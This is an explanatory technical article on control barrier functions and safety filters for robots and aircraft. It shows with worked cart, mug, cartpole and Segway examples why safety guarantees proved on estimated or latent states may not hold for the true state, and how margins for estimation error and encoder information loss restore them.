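# Safety guarantees about estimated states and what they guarantee about the world

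## States, estimates and safety certificates

A machine that moves on its own has to act on measurements. A delivery robot, for example, has cameras, a laser scanner and counters on its wheels. One program uses their readings to estimate the robot's position and speed, and another uses those estimates to choose its next movement. Control theorists can prove that the robot's estimated position will never enter a forbidden zone. Whether the robot itself stays out depends on how closely the estimates match its actual position and speed, which the proof does not establish.

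The *state*, written x, is the set of physical facts that determine whether the system is safe now and what can happen next. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a car on a race track with five numbers: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. Speed is included because a fast car near a wall has fewer ways to avoid hitting it than a slow one.

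An *observation* is what the sensors return, such as a camera image, and the *estimate*, written x̂, is the value the system computes for the state from its observations. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) model the sensor as a function that turns the state x into an observation, y = p(x). A second function, which engineers build by hand or train from data, turns the observation into an estimate, x̂ = x + e, where e is the *estimation error*. Dean and colleagues assume that each observation fits exactly one state, so some function could recover the state perfectly and all the error comes from using an imperfect one. This is a strong assumption for a camera, because states that differ only in what is hidden from view produce the same image.

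### Staying inside a set

In control theory, a system is safe if it stays inside a set of states called the *safe set*. A safety function h assigns a number to each state x, and the safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. The value h(x) is the *safety margin*, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. A set is *forward invariant* under a given controller if every path that starts in the set stays in it.

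Not every collection of harmless states can have this property. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that actions that break no rule now can still lead to states from which disaster is unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a wall at full speed from a few inches away hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states that break no rule now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which some course of action keeps every rule from then on. On their race track, the edge of the largest safe set moves farther from the walls as speed increases.

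Checking every possible path one by one is infeasible, so researchers look for a condition on single states. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the search back to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that for a smooth margin h whose slope is not zero on the edge of the set, the set is invariant exactly when the margin is not falling at any state where it equals zero. This condition is an awkward basis for a controller because it places no limit on how fast the margin can fall until the system is on the edge. Later work required that the margin never fall anywhere, which is safe but far too strict, because a robot under that rule could never move closer to an obstacle.

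The modern *barrier function* sits between these. In its simplest form, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α a positive constant.

Under this condition, the margin may shrink, but no faster than in proportion to its current value. When the margin is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the condition becomes Nagumo's. Multiplying the condition by e^(αt) shows that e^(αt)·h never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), and a margin that starts positive stays positive.

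Ames and colleagues state the general theorem by replacing αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero, and they require the controller's output to vary continuously with the state. They also give a converse for closed, bounded sets. If any such controller can keep the system inside the set, then h satisfies a barrier condition of this general kind, so requiring the condition doesn't rule out any of these sets that could be kept safe.

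A *certificate* is a proved statement that a system stays safe under stated assumptions, and a barrier function together with this theorem provides one. The other main way to obtain one is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which scores each state by the best result any control could achieve from it, where a path's result is its smallest margin. The states that score zero or more form the largest safe set. The standard method computes the scores on a grid, and Wang and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state.

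Most certificates are enforced through a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and changes or replaces it if it would lead out of the safe set. With a barrier function, the filter usually solves a small optimization problem at every instant to find, among the actions that satisfy the barrier condition, the one closest to the proposed action. The theorem holds regardless of what proposes the action. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes filters as a common addition to robots run by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn images and written instructions into movements.

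The commands that a safety filter modifies can also come from a human pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests from September 2024 of a filter based on barrier functions aboard a modified F-16. The pilot tried to fly through an altitude floor at 18,700 feet and across an invisible fence. For the floor, h was the altitude minus the floor height. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the filter blended the pilot's commands with a prepared turn, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and on its side of the fence.

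### A cart and a line

In the simplest case, a cart runs on a straight track and must not cross a painted line. Let x be its distance to the line in metres, positive on the permitted side. The motor sets the velocity u directly, so dx/dt = u, and a negative u means the cart is approaching the line. With h = x and α = 1 per second, the barrier condition is u ≥ −x. The cart may therefore approach at up to 4 metres per second when it is 4 metres from the line and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away, but it may not move any further forward once it is at the line.

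Suppose the controller is designed to reach the line as fast as possible. It outputs a large negative velocity, and the filter cuts this back to the limit, u = −x. The distance then decays as x(t) = x(0)·e^(−t), so the cart gets arbitrarily close to the line but never crosses it. A cart that starts at 4 metres is at 1.47 metres after one second, 0.54 after two and 0.03 after five.

Now let the estimate read 0.8 metres too high, x̂ = x + 0.8, and change nothing else. The filter has only x̂ to work with, so it enforces u ≥ −x̂, and the cart pushes forward at u = −(x + 0.8). From the same starting point:

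| Time (s) | Estimated margin x̂ (m) | True margin x (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.24 | −0.56 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.77 |

The cart crosses the line after about 1.8 seconds, still moving at 0.8 metres per second, and settles 0.8 metres beyond it. Meanwhile, the estimated margin falls towards zero but never drops below it.

The proof is correct. Because the bias is constant, the estimate changes at exactly the cart's velocity, so dx̂/dt = −x̂. The barrier condition therefore holds for x̂ at every instant, and x̂ stays positive, as the theorem guarantees. The condition fails for the true margin x. It requires u ≥ −x, and from the start the cart was moving 0.8 metres per second faster than this allows. An engineer who checked the filter's log afterwards would find no violation.

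The theorem's recovery property shifts by the same amount. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier condition which also holds outside the safe set brings the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. If the cart is half a metre past the line and the estimate is exact, the filter makes it retreat at half a metre per second or more. With the biased estimate, the filter reads +0.3 metres and lets the cart advance further.

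The sign of the error matters. An estimate that read 0.8 metres too *low* would stop the cart 0.8 metres short, which wastes track but harms nobody. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the same distinction for a much wider class of systems. Overestimating the safety quantity may compromise safety, while underestimating it is merely conservative, so a designer only needs a bound on the overestimate. Anyone who knew that the cart's reading was at most 0.8 metres too high could subtract that margin and make the cart safe. The effect of the error also depends on where the cart is sent. If it is told to park where the estimate reads 2 metres, it stops at 1.2 metres, which is still safe.

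### What the theorem is about

The cart's theorem holds for any quantity z that changes at rate u. If z starts at or above zero and u ≥ −z throughout, then z stays at or above zero. Substituting x̂ for z gives a true claim about the estimate, which is the variable the filter reads. The theorem also holds for the cart's true state x, but using it requires ensuring that u ≥ −x, and the filter has no access to x. Dean and colleagues make the general point that a controller needs exact knowledge of the state to enforce the barrier condition.

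*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines the safe set on the true state, even though the controller has only estimates, because safety matters only for the true system. The step from a certificate about the estimate to a claim about the true state can be called *transfer*. Transfer is automatic when estimates are perfect, which may be why the literature took so long to treat it separately. Rober, Jia and How (2026) observe in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that most existing safety filters still assume perfect state information.

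Real machines fail in the same way as the cart. When Rober and colleagues sent a four-legged robot through a field of obstacles, it collided despite a standard barrier filter because its position estimate had drifted. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) simulated a pursuit in which the pursuer had the true state and the fleeing vehicle had only an estimate. An ordinary reachability filter on the fleeing vehicle lowered the collision rate by only about one percentage point compared with no filter, because it intervened when the pursuer was already too close. The simulation deliberately used the worst-case pursuer, so this figure does not indicate how the filter would perform in a typical case.

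When a certified system does harm, three different things may have failed, and people run them together.

A safety guarantee can fail because the supposed barrier function is not one. Wang and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as certificates for small racing cars, and one training run with large learning errors kept the car safe in only 94 percent of trials, while the method's other runs reached 100 percent. A guarantee can also fail when the proof is sound but the machine does not behave like the model. The F-16's filter held the *commanded* g-force between 0.2 and 4 g, which would have been enough if the aircraft had responded with the simple lag in the model. The real response was more complicated, and the measured g-force overshot the limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues say that their assurances are "predicated on the choice of model".

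Whether a safety guarantee transfers from the estimated state to the world depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which is the problem in the cart example. A filter cannot establish that accuracy on its own. The literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) states that a filter of this kind does not by itself decide whether the state estimate is valid. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that a filter needs more than correct optimization, including fresh estimates with justified uncertainty bounds. Both make whoever supplies the estimate responsible for its validity.

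A system can stay within the limits set by h and still be unsafe if h leaves out a hazard. A cart that never crosses its line can still hit a person standing a metre in front of the line. In a milder example, the aircraft in some of the F-16 tests lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits on altitude, position or g-force covered. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack in future. Better sensors would not have helped, because the problem was a missing requirement.

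### World models and Goodhart's law

Much recent work on robots uses states that, unlike the cart's, have no name or unit. A *world model* predicts what will follow from an action. Engineers write some world models by hand and train others on recorded experience. A learned one typically compresses each camera image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that the model uses in place of quantities such as position and speed. Wang and colleagues mention filters trained entirely on latent states, for rules that are hard to put into equations, such as not spilling the contents of a container that a robot arm is carrying. The latent state replaces x̂ in these filters, but nobody can subtract x from it to get an error in metres, and several different true states may share the same latent state.

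*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, tends to lose its link to the goal once someone optimizes it. The estimated margin h(x̂) is a proxy for the true margin h(x), and a controller that operates at the filter's limit relies on that proxy. The cart is at most a mild case, because its 0.8-metre error existed before any optimization. Another form of the law is more worrying for a safety filter, and could arise when a planner compares many routes and chooses one because the estimated margin happens to be too high along it.

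## When a certificate about an estimate also holds of the world

The cart crossed its line because the filter kept x̂ positive while nothing tied x̂ to x. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, write the missing tie as an inequality. Let E be the function that takes the true state x to the latent state z. It combines the sensor with the *encoder*, the program that turns observations into z. Let φ be a function of z that the filter keeps at or above zero. Then φ certifies safety if

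φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every reachable state x,

where the reachable states are those the system can get to from its permitted starting points. If the inequality holds and φ stays at or above zero on the real machine, then h(x) does too, and the certificate transfers. Transfer can therefore fail in two ways. The filter may keep φ above zero in its model but not on the machine, or φ may overstate the true margin.

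An ordinary estimate is the case z = x̂. The cart's filter used φ(x̂) = x̂, which satisfies the barrier condition but fails this test because it overstates the true margin in every state. A valid barrier function therefore does not necessarily certify safety.

### States that share a latent state

The *fiber* over z is the set of true states that E maps to z. Suppose a robot arm carries an opaque mug and its camera films the mug from the side. A full mug and a half-full one give the same image and therefore the same z, so they lie on the same fiber, along with every fill level in between.

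A filter that reads only z has to give all these states the same verdict, because φ(z) is a single number. If φ is to certify safety, it can't exceed the smallest true margin on the reachable part of the fiber:

φ(z) ≤ inf { h(x) : E(x) = z, x reachable }.

The permitted tilt must therefore suit the fullest mug the robot might pick up. If people only hand it half-full mugs, the full mug isn't a reachable state and the filter can allow more tilt. When h is constant along a fiber, treating its states as one doesn't make the filter any stricter. The mug's colour doesn't affect h, so the encoder can safely discard it.

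The same rule appears elsewhere in control theory. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, trace it to 1988 work on supervisory control, where two sequences of events that a supervisor can't tell apart must not require conflicting decisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applies the idea to learning agents. Its filter tracks the set of states the agent could be in and allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe starting from every set that could result.

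Wan and colleagues also put a price on ambiguity. Take a gate that admits or refuses proposed actions, and an action that is safe in state x but unsafe in state x′. Let ᾱ be a bound on the chance that the gate admits anything unsafe in x′, and let β be the chance that it refuses the safe action in x. Let δ be the total variation distance between the sensor records that the two states produce, which is 0 if the records have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Then

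ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The paper is a draft, but the proof is short enough to check by hand. In x′ the gate admits the action with probability at most ᾱ. Changing the state from x′ to x changes the probability of any decision by at most δ, so the gate admits the action in x with probability at most ᾱ + δ. Since that probability is 1 − β, we get 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ. If the records are identical (δ = 0) and the gate errs at most 5 percent of the time in x′, it must refuse the safe action at least 95 percent of the time in x. With the same error rate and δ = 0.3, it must refuse at least 65 percent of the time.

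Partly observed systems can still be run safely. The mug's owner can make sure nobody hands the robot a full mug, which removes the dangerous state in advance. The robot can carry every mug as if it were full, since a small tilt is safe at any level. If no action is safe for every state on the fiber, the gate can hand control to a separately certified fallback. Wan and colleagues' theorem rules out only a gate that settles the question at runtime from records that don't contain the answer.

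### A failure that leaves no trace

The mug has a worst case, because it can't be more than full. Mootz and colleagues construct a system whose fiber has no worst case. It has two coordinates:

dx₁/dt = u
dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. The true margin, h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂ with ℓ positive, depends on both coordinates. When x₁ is held at zero and x₂ is above zero, x₂ grows exponentially because the constant a is negative.

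The latent model is dz/dt = u, which is exact because z is x₁. The filter uses the latent margin 1 − z, which satisfies the barrier condition at every rate α when the controller outputs u = 0.

Now start two copies of the system at x₁ = 0, one with x₂ = 0 and the other with x₂ slightly positive. In both copies z and u stay at zero forever. In one copy x₂ also stays at zero and the true margin stays at 1. In the other, x₂ grows. With a = −1, ℓ = 0.5 and a starting value of 0.1, its true margin is 1 − 0.05·e^t:

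| Time (s) | Latent margin, both copies | True margin, x₂ starts at 0 | True margin, x₂ starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.004 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −6.42 |

A more conservative φ doesn't help. To certify safety, φ(0) would have to be at most 1 − 0.05·e^t at every time t, and no number is low enough. So this system has no certifying function of z.

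A monitor placed after the encoder can't catch the failure either. It receives the history of z and u, which is the same for the safe and unsafe copies, so anything it computes from that history is also the same. This is true whether the monitor is a simple alarm or a neural network with a perfect memory. The most natural check, comparing the latent model's predictions with what z actually does, also fails because the predictions are exactly right in both copies. Only changing what reaches z, through a different encoder or another sensor, would distinguish the copies.

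The construction relies on three properties of the dropped coordinate: it can never be determined from z, it grows, and it can do unlimited harm. Removing any one of these properties changes the outcome.

Suppose x₂ affects the visible coordinate, so that dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂ with c not zero. A monitor that tracks how z changes can then recover the hidden value as x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c. The recovered value may be poor, since dividing by c multiplies any measurement error by 1/c. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂. But this is now an estimation problem, and control theory has tools for estimation.

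Suppose instead that a is positive, so that x₂ is stable. If x₁ is bounded, x₂ stays bounded and so does its effect on h, but that effect can still be larger than the latent margin. Mootz and colleagues hold z at 0.5 with b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, start x₂ anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8, and vary a. The latent margin is 0.5 in every case. At a = 0.8 the worst true margin is 0.1. At a = 0.5 it falls to zero, because x₂ can approach 0.5/a = 1 and cancel the whole latent margin. At a = 0.25 x₂ approaches 2 and the true margin approaches −0.5.

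Finally, suppose x₂ is still hidden and unstable, but the true margin contains ℓ·tanh(x₂), which never exceeds ℓ, instead of ℓ·x₂. Then φ(z) = 1 − z − ℓ certifies safety because it allows for the worst case of x₂. The filter keeps z at or below 1 − ℓ.

Mootz and colleagues' proof shows that such systems exist, but gives little indication of how common they are. Their other example is less contrived. A cartpole is a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller balances the pole by pushing the cart. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rate of turn and drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole moves in the same way wherever the cart is on the track, so the latent model loses no accuracy by leaving the cart out. But the system is safe only while the cart stays within 2 metres of the centre of the track. In two simulated runs with the same initial pole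 angle, one cart started at rest in the centre and the other at 1.5 metres, moving at 0.5 metres per second. Their latent records were identical, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

### The margin for model error

The positive results start from a theorem by Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. Searching for barrier functions takes far more computation as the number of state variables grows, so they wanted to design the controller and its barrier in a smaller latent space and carry the guarantee back to the original system. They measure the latent model's error by a number γ, which is an upper bound on the difference between the latent state z's actual rate of change and the rate the model predicts, over all true states in the domain.

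Let L be the steepest slope of φ, so that an error of γ in the motion of z changes dφ/dt by at most Lγ. If φ satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model, then on the real machine

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

When φ drops to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero and φ can't fall further. The machine therefore stays in the set where φ ≥ −Lγ/α. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 1, a latent margin that stays above zero in the model could fall to −0.1 in reality.

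Lutkus and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. A handwritten encoder reduces the full state from six numbers to three, which give the relative position of the cars and the heading of the controlled car. An unmodelled disturbance pushes the cars together at a speed of up to 1, so γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of at least 5. In the simulation the controlled car reached its goal and kept the required distance, even though the disturbance always acted in the worst direction.

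The encoder in this example preserves the distance between the cars, on which safety depends. All states on a fiber therefore have the same distance, and the step from φ to h needs no further assumption. For other encoders, Lutkus and colleagues handle the step with an assumption. They define the latent safe set as the latent states that no unsafe state maps to, and require the certified set to lie inside it. They note in a footnote that this can exclude safe states when the encoder fails to distinguish them from unsafe ones.

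The theorem is sound, but its assumption makes it easy to overlook how much the true margin varies among states that share a z, which the theorem doesn't measure. In the system with the growing hidden coordinate, every fiber contains an unsafe state, so the latent safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply, even though γ is zero. An engineer who finds that γ is small and subtracts Lγ/α still has the harder task of accounting for the variation within each fiber.

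Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, solve a related problem. They design a barrier for a simple model of a quadrotor drone and enforce it on the full dynamics, after subtracting a margin that grows with the mismatch between the drone and its closest counterpart in the simple model. Their filter receives the drone's full state, so it can compute the mismatch at every instant. A filter that receives only a lossy encoding of the state can't, because the encoding doesn't determine where on the fiber the machine is.

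### The margin for the fiber

Mootz and colleagues add the missing term. On each fiber they choose one reachable state as a reference, written x_z, and define the *fiber defect* as the largest drop in the true margin from the reference to any other reachable state on the fiber:

D(z) = sup { h(x_z) − h(x) : E(x) = z, x reachable }.

If the reference mug could tilt 30 degrees before spilling and the fullest mug on the same fiber could tilt 12, the defect is 18 degrees. Emptier mugs don't affect the defect, because they are safer than the reference. Unlike a bound on estimation error, the defect is determined by the encoder, so better sensing does not reduce it.

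Let D without an argument be the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The transfer bound requires that φ satisfy the barrier condition in the latent model, that the model error be at most γ, that D be finite, and that φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) on every fiber. If the system starts with φ ≥ −Lγ/α, then at all later times

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

If L = 1, γ = 0.1, α = 1 and D = 0.5, model error can let φ fall to −0.1. The reference state on the current fiber then has a true margin of at least −0.1, because φ never exceeds the margin there. The machine may be elsewhere on the fiber, where the margin can be up to 0.5 lower, so its true margin is at least −0.6. Raising α to 10 shrinks the model-error term to 0.01 but does not change the 0.5.

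The designer has to ensure that φ(z) ≤ h(x_z), a requirement Mootz and colleagues call calibration. In the biased cart example, the latent model was exact and each estimate matched one true position, so γ and D were both zero and the bound would have guaranteed h ≥ 0. The cart still ended 0.8 metres past the line because the filter was not calibrated: its φ was 0.8 too high at every reference state.

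A floor of −0.6 limits how unsafe the system can become, which is not yet a proof of safety. To get one, the designer makes the filter enforce the barrier condition on φ − 0.6 instead of φ. In the latent model this means dφ/dt ≥ −(φ − 0.6). Model error can subtract 0.1, so on the real machine

dφ/dt ≥ −(φ − 0.6) − 0.1 = 0.5 − φ.

The right-hand side is zero at φ = 0.5, so a machine that starts with φ at or above 0.5 keeps it there. Subtracting the defect of 0.5 leaves a true margin of at least zero.

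The designer has to check that the machine can satisfy the stricter rule. At φ = 0.5 the latent model must allow φ to *rise* at a rate of 0.1 or more, and a vehicle that can stop at its old boundary may be unable to reverse at the new one. The smaller set may also be empty. If φ never exceeds 0.4, for example, the guarantee covers no state.

### Detectability

The bound is useful only if D is finite. Mootz and colleagues show that a version of *detectability* determines whether it is. Control theorists call a system detectable if any part of its state that the outputs don't reveal dies away by itself.

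If the dropped coordinates contract, meaning that any two of their values get closer over time, and the visible part drives them with bounded strength, then every fiber has a finite width. Suppose the dropped coordinates start within 0.2 of zero, contract at rate 1, and receive a drive of at most 0.1. They then stay within 0.2 + 0.1/1 = 0.3 of zero, so two states on one fiber are at most 0.6 apart. If h changes by at most 0.5 per unit along the fiber, the defect is at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

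For linear systems, the answer is almost complete. If two states produce the same record, the controller sends both the same commands. The commands cancel in the difference between the states, so this difference grows or shrinks according to the system's own dynamics. No controller can influence it, even one that remembers everything it has received. Each hidden direction therefore either decays or grows. If h doesn't depend on any growing hidden direction, the defect is finite and every calibrated barrier transfers with a finite margin. If h does depend on one, no continuous certifying function exists.

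The result assumes that the visible part of the state and the set of starting points are bounded, and its negative half needs a mild further condition on the starting points. The result does not cover hidden directions that neither grow nor decay exponentially, such as the position of a cart that rolls without friction. These can drift without limit, so an engineer has to examine the reachable fibers directly.

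The condition is weaker than ordinary detectability, which requires every hidden direction to decay. For example, the condition allows a robot's odometer to count upwards forever without the encoder recording it, as long as safety doesn't depend on the count. For a linear model, an engineer can check the condition with a short matrix calculation before training a controller or a barrier.

### Measuring the two margins on learned encoders

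To see how large the two terms are in practice, Mootz and colleagues trained small neural-network encoders on simulated cartpoles. Each encoder compressed the state from four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation) to two. The true margin was h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres, so it was 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end.

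They trained 30 plain encoders to predict the motion of z and to imitate an expert controller. They trained another 30 with the added goal that a linear readout of z should recover the cart's position. Everything else was the same, including the 40 expert runs used for training.

| Measurement | Plain encoders | Encoders with position readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovered cart position (m) | 0.139 | 0.006 |
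| Latent-model error γ, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Latent-model error γ, range | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable safe region at α = 4 | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Controllers built on the two kinds of encoder imitated the expert equally well. All 30 controllers built on encoders with the readout kept the cart on the track in every test run, as did 29 of the 30 built on plain encoders. Test runs alone would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of encoder.

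The model error was not a useful warning either. If anything, it was larger for the encoders with the readout, though the ranges overlap and the difference could be chance. The fiber defect separated the two groups completely. For a typical plain encoder, the defect is about 0.8 and the model-error term is about 0.2, so together they offset the whole true margin, which never exceeds 1. For a typical encoder with the readout, the two terms add up to about 0.4.

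The same division held when α changed. The number of readout encoders with a usable region rose from 3 at α = 1 to 19, 29 and 30 at α = 2, 4 and 8, because a higher α shrinks the model-error term. No plain encoder had a usable region at any of these values. The one plain encoder that let the cart leave the track is a small example of the danger, because its latent margin was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

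These figures support using the defect as a diagnostic, but they don't certify any of the encoders. Mootz and colleagues estimated both terms from samples, and a sample can miss the worst state on a fiber. They also didn't build a filter that enforces the shifted barrier. The encoders took the true state as input, and the true cart position was available as a training target. Models trained on camera images have neither, and those are the models for which engineers most want a latent filter.

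### What the sensor never delivered

Retraining can fix an encoder that discards the cart's position if the observations contain that position. Dean and colleagues assumed that each observation fits exactly one state, which rules out any loss at the sensor. Without that assumption, several states can produce the same observation, and no later component can use that observation to tell them apart. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examines failures caused by such missing information, some of them on real robots.

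Past observations can help, because two states that look alike now may have looked different earlier. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes tests in which an aircraft had to stay aligned with a runway. A single noisy reading was consistent with several positions that needed different steering corrections. A filter that used only the current reading had to block almost every action to reduce failures. Filters that used the history gave better trade-offs between failures and blocked actions, but even they could not "recover information that the sensor channel never supplied."

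Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, calculate a ceiling on what any controller can achieve with a given sensor. For a single decision that either succeeds or fails, the ceiling depends on two numbers. One is q, the success rate of the best action chosen without looking. The other is I, the information that an observation carries about the state, measured as their mutual information. The ceiling is the largest success rate p for which

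p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I.

The left-hand side measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability p differs from one that lands heads with probability q. If the sensor carries no information, I is zero and p can't exceed q. If a robot succeeds half the time without its sensor, and the sensor supplies 0.1 units of information (with natural logarithms), no controller can succeed more than about 72 percent of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the neural network or the training method.

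In one simulation, a robot faced six cylindrical obstacles at random positions, took one depth reading, and then chose one of ten paths. With a sensor that measured distance along only 5 rays, no controller could avoid collisions in more than 79 percent of such scenes on average. With 50 rays, a trained neural network avoided them about 86 percent of the time, which is better than any controller could do with 5 rays.

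The 0.79 holds with 95 percent confidence because Majumdar and colleagues computed it from sampled scenes. It also assumes that their model of the sensor's noise is right. Since 0.79 is an upper bound, the best controller for the 5-ray sensor could do worse.

The ceiling can be high even with a poor sensor, because some tasks need little information. In another of their examples, a robot on a short row of cells has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and its sensor reports a random cell. The fixed sequence left, right, right reaches the goal from every starting cell. It earns 3.425 points on average, and the ceiling for that sensor is 3.5.

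## Adding a margin for estimation error

Engineers usually can't remove estimation error, but they can try to bound it. Suppose they know a distance ε that the error never exceeds. The filter can then allow an action only if the barrier condition holds at every state within ε of the estimate. The true state is one of these, so the condition holds there too, and the certificate applies to the true state.

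This requirement is strict because a single action has to suit all of those states. Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar and may be slightly left or right of its centre. It should swerve towards whichever side it is on. If the estimate is too imprecise to show which side that is, neither swerve passes the test for both positions, so the robot may have to brake even though each position has a safe swerve.

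### The condition, term by term

Checking every state within ε at each instant would be slow. Dean and colleagues replace that check with a single inequality that the filter evaluates at the estimate. They consider systems whose motion has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input. The safety margin of such a system changes at the rate

dh/dt = F(x) + G(x)·u.

Here F(x) is how fast the margin changes when the controller does nothing, and G(x) is how much each unit of control adds to that rate. The barrier condition is therefore

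F(x) + G(x)·u + αh(x) ≥ 0.

The filter knows these three terms only at x̂, and each could be lower at x. How much lower depends on how steeply it varies with the state. Let L_F, L_G and L_h be the steepest slopes of F, G and h. If x is within ε of x̂, then

- F(x) ≥ F(x̂) − L_F·ε
- αh(x) ≥ αh(x̂) − αL_h·ε
- G(x)·u ≥ G(x̂)·u − L_G·ε·|u|

Adding the three lines shows that the true barrier condition holds whenever

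F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + αh(x̂) − ε(L_F + αL_h + L_G·|u|) ≥ 0.

This is the measurement-robust barrier condition. When ε = 0, it reduces to the ordinary barrier condition. It stays convex in u, so a standard solver can still find the closest permitted action quickly. The error bound ε can vary with the observation, so an engineer can make it larger for a foggy image than for a clear one.

The last term requires a larger allowance for error when the control input is larger. Suppose that, at the estimate, each unit of thrust adds 1 to the rate of change of a drone's margin, but L_G·ε is 0.2, so the true figure could be as low as 0.8. One unit of thrust could then add 0.2 less than estimated, and ten units could add 2 less. More thrust still helps, since every unit adds at least 0.8. If L_G·ε were 1.3, thrust could lower the margin, and in the worst case more thrust would do more harm.

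The condition can therefore be impossible to satisfy. Some action satisfies it if at least one of these holds:

ε < |G(x̂)| / L_G

ε < (F(x̂) + αh(x̂)) / (L_F + αL_h)

If the upper inequality holds, control improves safety by more than its uncertainty can reduce it, so a large enough input is sufficient. If the lower one holds, the system is safe enough with no input. Checking feasibility in advance requires using true states instead of estimates, and Dean and colleagues show that this halves the permitted ε.

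When neither inequality holds, the filter cannot return an action. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter miss the condition by some amount but penalizes it heavily. The filter then always returns an action, but the guarantee no longer holds in the states where the condition is hardest to meet. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this version does not necessarily enforce safety.

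### The cart with a margin

For the cart on its track, h = x and the motor sets the velocity directly, so F = 0 and G = 1 everywhere. Neither varies with the state, which makes L_F and L_G zero. With α = 1 and L_h = 1, only one correction remains, and the filter's rule becomes

u ≥ −x̂ + ε.

With ε = 0.5 metres, the rule is u ≥ −x̂ + 0.5. Since x̂ = x + e, this is the same as u ≥ −x + (0.5 − e). For any error e up to 0.5 metres, 0.5 − e is at least zero, so the true condition u ≥ −x holds, even if the error changes from moment to moment.

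A controller that drives at the line as fast as the filter allows will settle at x = 0.5 − e when the error is constant:

| Constant error e (m) | Where the cart settles |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 m short of the line |
| 0 | 0.5 m short |
| 0.5 | at the line |
| 0.8 | 0.3 m past the line |

The top two rows show that, with the margin added, a cart with perfect sensors loses half a metre of usable track, and one whose sensor already errs on the safe side loses a whole metre.

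The bottom row shows a smaller version of the failure in the original example. Starting at 4 metres, the cart follows x(t) = 4.3·e^(−t) − 0.3 and crosses the line after about 2.7 seconds. The filter enforces u ≥ −x̂ + 0.5 at every instant, and the estimated margin levels off at 0.5 metres, so the log again contains no violation. The proof now covers the true state, but only if the error stays within 0.5 metres.

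### A simulated Segway

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled platform that has to balance. The safe set limited the combinations of pitch angle and pitch rate. In one test, they shifted every pitch angle reading by a constant 0.2. The standard filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter with ε = 0.2 kept it inside.

In the other, more realistic test, a fixed virtual camera filmed the Segway, and a regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and pitch. Again the standard filter failed and the robust filter, with the same ε, succeeded from the same starting point. The largest estimation error was 0.183 with the standard filter and 0.201 with the robust one.

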